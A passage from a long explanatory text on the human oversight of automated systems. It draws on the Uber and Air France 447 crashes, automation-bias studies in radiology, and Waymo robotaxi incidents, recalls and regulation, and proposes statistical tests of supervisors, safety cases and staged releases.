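At 45 mph, the car covered about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. By the braking rule used earlier, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 64 metres to stop. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency and criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators. A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. Such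 a camera can prevent a crash only if an alarm sounds when the driver's eyes leave the road, or if someone reviews the recordings and acts on them before an accident.

### Taking over without warning

In a level 3 car, the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond. The average was 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly with a phone or tablet in their hands. They also reacted faster after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, so the first takeover is the best guide to how a surprised driver will react.

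The average response time is the wrong figure for a safety decision. If a car gives ten seconds' warning, the buyer needs to know what share of drivers take longer than that to take the wheel. Drivers also need time to regain steady control of the steering, which took 35 to 40 seconds in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014).

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had minutes to recover, but they didn't understand what was happening. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because its speed readings no longer agreed. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. They needed to hold the usual nose angle and thrust for about a minute, until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up.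 The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

The stall warning sounded for almost a minute without either pilot mentioning it. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the reading, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the warning back. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but couldn't work out the problem in time. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

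Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and landed safely, so the handover was manageable. This crew took the controls within seconds and would have passed a test that recorded only how quickly a pilot took over. A test has to record whether the pilot does the right thing and how long that takes.

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Even an alert person with plenty of time may accept a wrong answer from a machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the grades themselves, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

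| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists might have been more careful if a patient's treatment had depended on their answers, but they might equally have been less careful with a product they had used for a year without noticing a mistake.

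Newer experiments don't give much reason to rely on experience or training. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that experience didn't reliably predict which of 140 radiologists benefited from AI assistance when reading chest X-rays. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

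Tan cites a review that found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent it. Tan also cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A supplier who adds explanations to the screen may therefore raise the supervisors' confidence without raising c.

People can also trust a system too little. The clinical officers in Nairobi, for example, ignored much of their software's good advice. A test has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, or a supervisor who distrusts everything will score well.

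### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

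One likely reason is that the person has to know when to trust the machine. A doctor who is less accurate than the software overall may also be poor at spotting its errors, and will then replace many good answers with bad ones. The result also depended on the task. Combinations did worse when people had to choose between options, as supervisors of a networked controller nearly always do, than when they had to create something, such as a text or an image.

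The experiments in the analysis appeared before mid-2023, and in most of them the person and the AI worked on every case together. Later work with stronger models shows a similar shortfall. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those with ordinary reference works 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. But Sweden's MASAI trial got good results by dividing the work, using software to choose which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

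A buyer should ask how well the machine alone, the people alone and the two together perform on the same cases. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent the few fatal errors, but the supplier should have to show that they do.

### What happens to skill

The colonoscopy study from the previous section is the closest look so far at what happens to experts who get used to software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The doctors were very experienced. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

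The fall in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in effort or patients may have contributed to it, as well as a loss of skill. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI in that period was only 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI beforehand. Since such software usually raises detection, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that doctors had less time to look for them.

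Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised thousands of times. They may instead have started waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that might disappear after a few days without it. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year and test them all unaided at the start and the end.

The record for pilots is longer. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. This too is a correlation. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who rely on automation stay proficient, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew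 by hand.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistants can fail as a group even if each is alert, skilled and suitably sceptical. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across almost a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but an unsure car can ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo wrote that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

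California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, asked for details. Waymo at first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential, then released it. Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first signals failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 3 pm the company began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

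Over those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo says it can't be sure that the car needed help every time. The count also leaves out how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute wait counts the same as an hour spent blocking a junction.

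SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described a March 2026 hearing on the blackout. It wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Its count of at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand matches Waymo's percentage. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators the company had for each car.

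Emergency staff couldn't easily reach a person at Waymo either. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor had to contact the company's executives himself.

An assistant who answers one car at a time may not be able to clear a jam. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone would have had to see the whole street to decide which to move first.

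Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is probably a better remedy than hiring hundreds of people to answer the same question repeatedly, but it only deals with blackouts. On 18 November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Slow answers may not have contributed to that failure, but a flood could also cause many cars to request help at once.

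### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose 800 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes, which makes 24,000 encounters an hour. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per answer, they can give 8,400 answers an hour. A queue starts to grow once more than about 35% of the encounters lead to a question. (These are illustrative figures, apart from the 70.)

The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting car isn't reaching new signals. Once the assistants are fully busy, the average stop settles at

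stop = cars / answers per minute − minutes of driving between questions

With 70 assistants giving 140 answers a minute, each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 5.7 minutes. If half of the encounters lead to a question, a car drives for four minutes between questions and stands still for the other 1.7 minutes. The table also covers the case where only 20 assistants are free, perhaps because the others are helping cars in other cities.

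| Share of signals that lead to a question | 70 assistants: average stop | Cars stopped at once | 20 assistants: average stop | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 minutes | 38 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 50% | 1.7 minutes | 240 | 16 minutes | 640 |
| 100% | 3.7 minutes | 520 | 18 minutes | 720 |

In practice, the stopped cars would also block other traffic and each other, which could lead to more questions.

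Waymo's published figures suggest that the number of dark signals alone didn't cause its problem. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour, and every car had sent a request for help, answering each request in 30 seconds would have kept 58 assistants busy. A team of 70 with no other work could just have managed that. So either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, far fewer assistants were available to San Francisco, or the cars sent many requests that didn't end in a successful crossing. Waymo hasn't published enough to show which.

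The figure of 70 assistants on duty comes from February 2026, two months after the blackout. Waymo then had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Keeping the same ratio would take about 105 assistants, and Waymo hasn't published a newer staff figure.

Politicians have focused mostly on a different delay, the time signals take to travel between cars and assistants. In a comparison by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the worst case was 500. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. These delays matter a great deal if someone is steering the car remotely, but for a stationary car that needs advice, they are tiny compared with a two-minute wait in a queue. A city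 should ask for the full time from question to answer, including the slowest 1% of cases in the busiest hour.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A supervisor who answers quickly can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

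The car had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer led it to break the law. This counts towards q in the oversight arithmetic. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake isn't limited to people looking through a camera.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or had received out-of-date information. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local licence, but this one worked in Michigan, so a missing American licence is the less likely explanation. The investigators hadn't determined the cause when they published their account.

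If an assistant wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer, but if they wrongly answer "no", it may hit a child. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that resembles a stopped school bus. If, for illustration, each were independently wrong once in 100 times, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But a blurred picture could mislead both of them, and a second answer takes up staff time, which is scarce when many cars need help.

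### A test for supervisors

A buyer can measure c by planting errors. Airports already do this by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of a real bag and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. A hospital could slip scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong software reports into a radiologist's list, and a robotaxi company could show its assistants recorded scenes. The system must withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it. Tests of drivers and pilots belong in a simulator or on a closed track, because planting an error in a car on a public road could kill someone.

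The planted errors should be rare, since people catch more errors when they expect more of them. Suppose 20 supervisors each make 100 decisions a day, and one decision in 200 contains a planted error. After ten working days, the buyer will have results for 100 planted errors. If the supervisors catch 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 71% to 87%. The buyer should also sort the misses by type, because a team that catches every obvious error and misses every subtle one can have the same overall catch rate as a team that misses at random.

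The same records give q. By the rule of three, showing that supervisors wrongly override fewer than 0.5% of correct decisions takes about 600 correct decisions with no wrong overrides. If any occur, the buyer needs a larger sample. The test should hide the machine's answer in some cases to get the supervisors' unaided result, which the three-way comparison needs.

Drills for sudden handovers need to come as a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. The pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well when these were presented as in training, but much less reliably when they came unexpectedly. An employer should therefore run drills at unannounced times, including the end of a night shift, and record how long the person takes to do the correct thing. As with Garmin's Autoland, 59 drills without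 a failure would show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such handovers succeed.

For remote assistants, the buyer also needs a peak-load trial. The company can replay the questions from its busiest hour to the staff on duty at two, three and then five times the original rate, until the wait exceeds a limit agreed beforehand. It should repeat the trial with a third of the staff missing, and have someone call the emergency hotline during the trial. The results show how large a fleet the team can support. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail (2025) that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. In the same article, Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. A trial that includes only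 dark traffic lights wouldn't provide that proof, because an earthquake could also damage roads and cut the mobile network.

Staff who serve as the fallback need regular, scored practice without the machine. Gan and Gan propose using detection tests to estimate how fast unaided skill declines, and comparing that skill with the level the organisation needs until retraining takes effect. The same tests can reveal a checking program that has stopped working without anyone noticing. If a hospital needs its radiologists to find 80% of brain bleeds without software and their score drops from 90% to 84% in six months, it should increase their practice then, while the software is still running.

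A supplier whose supervisors fail one of these tests will often offer to retrain them. The buyer should then repeat the test with new planted errors. Until the team passes, the buyer should limit the machine to work that is safe even if supervisors catch only the share of errors they caught in the failed test.

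## Approving, updating and withdrawing a system

A robotaxi company that has tested its cars, fallback and remote staff still has to persuade a regulator that the results together show that the service is safe. It can do this with a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, and the American standard UL 4600 covers safety cases for driverless vehicles.

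### A safety case for a driverless taxi at night

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. An operator might claim, for example, that taxis running version 12 of the software, on dry streets in the harbour district between 10 pm and 5 am, injure pedestrians no more often than sober working drivers do. "Our taxis are safe at night" would be too vague because it doesn't specify the software, the conditions or a standard of safety.

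The argument divides this into smaller claims that would together make it true, and the company attaches evidence to each. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would break the argument even if all the evidence is accurate. Part of the case might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person in time | 600 trials with a dummy in dark clothes, no misses | Every dummy stood upright, but people sometimes lie in the road at night |
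| The car can stop in that distance | Braking tests with worn tyres | Street cleaners wet the road at 3 am |
| The car detects when it is outside its operating conditions | Recorded drives into rain and fog | Nobody listed broken street lights as a condition |
| Remote assistants answer in time | Response times from the day shift | The night shift has a third of the staff |

An approver also needs to check whether the test results support the claim. By the rule of three, 600 trials without a miss show only that the sensors miss fewer than 0.5% of people. If 2,000 people a year step out in front of the taxis at night, the cars could still fail to detect ten of them. Adding a separate radar with the same limit would reduce that to one person in 20 years, but only if the two systems fail independently. Someone lying in the road could make that assumption false too, because a low, still shape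 may be hard for both to detect.

The company can answer a defeater with a new test or by narrowing the claim, for example to hours when nobody cleans the streets. It can also leave the defeater open and let the regulator decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It shouldn't start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer should therefore write down possible defeaters before reading the company's answers.

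### Releasing it in stages

Most of this evidence comes from tests, so a careful company introduces the system gradually. It can begin with silent running, the trial suggested earlier for hospitals, in which the software receives real data but nobody acts on its output. This works less well for a car, because if the software would have turned left where the human driver waited, nobody finds out how the oncoming traffic would have reacted.

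The system next goes into real use under limited conditions, such as quiet streets in daylight with a safety driver. The company can then remove the safety driver from a small group of cars, then add more cars and harder conditions as the results come in. Each update should go through a shorter version of the same sequence.

Before each stage, the company needs a stopping rule that states how many errors will halt the release. Suppose the present version makes two serious errors per 100,000 miles, such as running a red light, and the company wants to catch a new version that is ten times worse. If each taxi drives 40,000 miles a year and the errors are independent, two possible rules compare as follows:

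| First group | Miles driven | Halt after | Chance of halting a version that is no worse | Chance of halting one ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 taxis for one week | 7,700 | 2 errors | 1% | 46% |
| 50 taxis for two weeks | 77,000 | 5 errors | 2% | Over 99% |

The smaller trial would let the bad version through more than half the time. Some errors, such as driving on after hitting someone, are so serious that a single one should halt a release. If the company chooses the rule after seeing the results, it will be tempted to explain each error away.

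Halting a release helps cars that already have the new software only if they can go back to the older version. Airbus's 2025 recall relied mostly on restoring older software, while the computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's update couldn't download a repair. The company should practise restoring the older version on cars that have already run the new one, because the new version may have changed stored maps or settings in ways the old one can't read. Going back can also reopen a security flaw that the update closed, so the older version needs its own security fixes.

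### Who has to prove what

The law requires very different amounts of proof before these systems go into use:

| System | Proof before use | Changes to the software | How an authority can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The maker shows the FAA or EASA that the design meets airworthiness rules | Changes that affect safety need approval | Grounding or a compulsory repair |
| Car in the United States | The maker certifies its own compliance with federal standards | No prior approval | Recall |
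| Robotaxi in California | The company obtains state permits | The state approves changes to operating conditions | Restriction or loss of the permit |
| Medical software in the United States | The maker usually shows the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar product | Significant changes need a new review, unless the FDA agreed to them in advance | Recall |
| Connected appliance in the EU | From December 2027, the maker shows that it meets security rules, usually by its own assessment | The maker supplies security updates | Order to stop sales or recall |

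Aircraft makers face the most demanding review, although regulators delegate much of the checking to the makers' own staff, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Developers of conventional aircraft software trace every requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. They can't do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA instead asks them to show that the data cover the operating conditions. The guidance covers software that assists people or works alongside them; EASA has left more independent software for later. The FAA's roadmap, from the same year, separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Makers still have no settled method for getting approval for a neural network that lands an airliner unsupervised.

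American carmakers need no such approval. Federal standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether software can drive. NHTSA can act when it finds a safety defect, usually after the cars are in use.

California also requires permits for self-driving cars. A testing permit limits what a company can charge the public, while a deployment permit allows a commercial service, as California DMV (2021) explained when it issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo. The state's utilities commission must also approve any service that carries paying passengers. A change in operating conditions can involve both agencies. After the DMV approved such a change in November 2025, Waymo sent the commission a map of the approved area and asked it to accept the updated documents.

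The DMV's April 2026 rules added stricter safety criteria for permits and standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. Police can now cite a driverless car for a traffic offence, and emergency officials can order a company to clear its fleet from an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The order would help at a fire, but the two-minute limit would be hard to meet for cars that have already stopped and are waiting for advice.

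The FDA has the most practical arrangement for software that changes often. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and the results each test must achieve. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

For example, a plan might let a maker retrain mammogram software for a new scanner if sensitivity stays at about 90%, measured to within 5 percentage points. Measuring it that precisely would take about 140 confirmed cancers. If six women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, the maker would need images from about 23,000 women. The plan wouldn't cover using the same software to look for a different disease.

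The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected household products. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being actively exploited. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and include security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. These duties should help with the weak passwords and abandoned appliances described earlier. But the Act is about security, so it offers less protection against a faulty update that stops a refrigerator from cooling.

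### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The Act also requires whoever uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

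These conditions resemble the framework by Gaube and colleagues, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a supervisor must catch and no limit on wrong overrides. A provider could install a stop button, write a good manual and still have supervisors who miss most errors. Technical standards may eventually set these figures. Until they do, a buyer should put them in the contract.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management and heating supply. For AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft have separate EU approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. An ordinary home thermostat is unlikely to count as high-risk.

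### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how American oversight works when a software update introduces a dangerous fault. The cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

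The update would have defeated a safety case's claim that this feature was harmless, even though nobody had changed the feature. An engineer who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate could easily have missed the problem. The gradual release didn't reveal it in time either. The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September.

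In October NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo car that had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta, near children who were getting off. NHTSA said Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault.

The school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo's robotaxis since the school year began. On 20 November it asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling, from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). The district said that Waymo refused, and by 1 December it had recorded a twentieth violation (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving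 around stopped school buses* (2025)).

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after it had updated the software in all of them. American law requires a company to report a safety defect even after repairing it. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes an earlier recall, over collisions with chains and gates, that Waymo issued more than four months after updating all the affected cars. A recall of this kind doesn't take any robotaxis off the road, but it creates a public record that others can use to check the repair.

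Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). By late January, however, the Austin district had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026). In one of the new violations, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. This gave the waiting car a reason to move off other than the one the update had removed. Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs, according to the NTSB.

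On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete. This shows that the fix didn't solve the whole problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, since almost a year had passed since the repair, compared with about two months between the faulty software's wide release and the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

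### How long a fix has to hold

Whether a clean record proves a fix depends on how often the fault occurred before. Suppose the old software would have caused b events over some amount of driving. If the fix reduced the rate by a factor of k, the new software would cause b/k events on average. By the rule of three, seeing none shows with 95% confidence that the reduction is at least that large if b/k is 3 or more, so

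b = 3 × k

To show a tenfold reduction, Waymo would therefore need a clean record over enough driving for the old software to have caused 30 events. The 12 citations came in a little over seven weeks, or about 1.6 a week, which gives these times if the amount of driving near school buses stays the same:

| Reduction to show | Old events needed, none seen since | School weeks | Old events needed, one seen since | School weeks |
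|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 6 | 4 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Ten times fewer | 30 | 18 | 47 | 29 |
| A hundred times fewer | 300 | 182 | 474 | 288 |

Twelve citations are too few to fix the old rate precisely. Allowing for that raises the 30 to about 34, or 21 school weeks.

There were roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to 9 November, excluding the summer holiday, so Waymo's clean record is about long enough to suggest a tenfold reduction. A larger fleet would strengthen that evidence, but the company also paused service in Texas and Georgia for part of May because of flooding.

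The bigger problems with using this record are when it starts and which software and procedures it covers. Waymo started counting after the last citation, and almost any series of events contains a clean stretch if the start is picked afterwards. A fair test of the November 2025 fix has to start on 17 November 2025 and include the violations that winter. The record since March is better evidence about the software and procedures Waymo has used since then, provided they haven't changed much.

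Citations also miss some events. The first known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring, led to no citation. NHTSA should ask for the number of times a car moved past an extended stop arm and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. It could then calculate a rate per stopped bus, which wouldn't depend on police cameras, school holidays or the size of the fleet.

### The freeway ban

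On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating them on 16 June. The changes included making the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

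Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on Waymo's later filings. On 5 November three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo tightened its limits that day, but three more cars entered a work zone on 9 November.

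The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026)). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets, but still tests there with trained staff at the wheel.

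On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported the next day that the company was still working on a fix for the recall over closed freeway lanes. The other recall followed a collision in May. A car had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

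The proof-of-fix calculation could have given false reassurance here. In spring, cars running the old software entered closed lanes 13 times in 38 days, a rate that would have produced about 34 entries in the 98 days between 25 June and 1 October. If there were none in that period, Waymo could have claimed a tenfold reduction under the rule above, just before its cars made 11 more entries in 40 days.

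The rule assumes that events are independent, but the 13 entries fell on only three days. Several cars running the same software may meet the same closure and make the same mistake, so 13 entries can represent far fewer than 13 separate failures. Entries appeared on three of 38 days, a rate that would give about eight days in 98. That is enough to show only that the rate fell by a factor of about 2.6. The number of closures handled correctly would be better evidence than the number of days without trouble.

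Like other fixes, new limits on where the cars may drive can fail, so they also need proof that they work. After some cars drove into floods, Waymo added weather limits and updated its maps in all affected vehicles by 20 April (NHTSA (2026)). It still had to pause service in two states in May. A complete freeway ban is much easier to enforce, because the car doesn't have to recognise a flood or a closed lane to comply.

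The ban also shows the advantage of permits. While the cars stay in service, NHTSA has to investigate whether the school-bus repair worked, but the DMV could stop freeway driving within days and leave Waymo to prove that it should resume. Koopman said this was firmer than regulators had been before, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also pointed out that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports, so it has a strong reason to want to return to them soon.

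The DMV could require Waymo to test its cars at 300 different closures with a specialist at the wheel, including some at night and some marked only by patrol cars. If the specialist never had to intervene, the DMV could conclude with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1% of such closures. A fleet that encountered 100 closures a week (an illustrative figure) could still wrongly enter about one a week. The DMV should therefore also require Waymo to route its cars away from every closure that road crews announce in advance.
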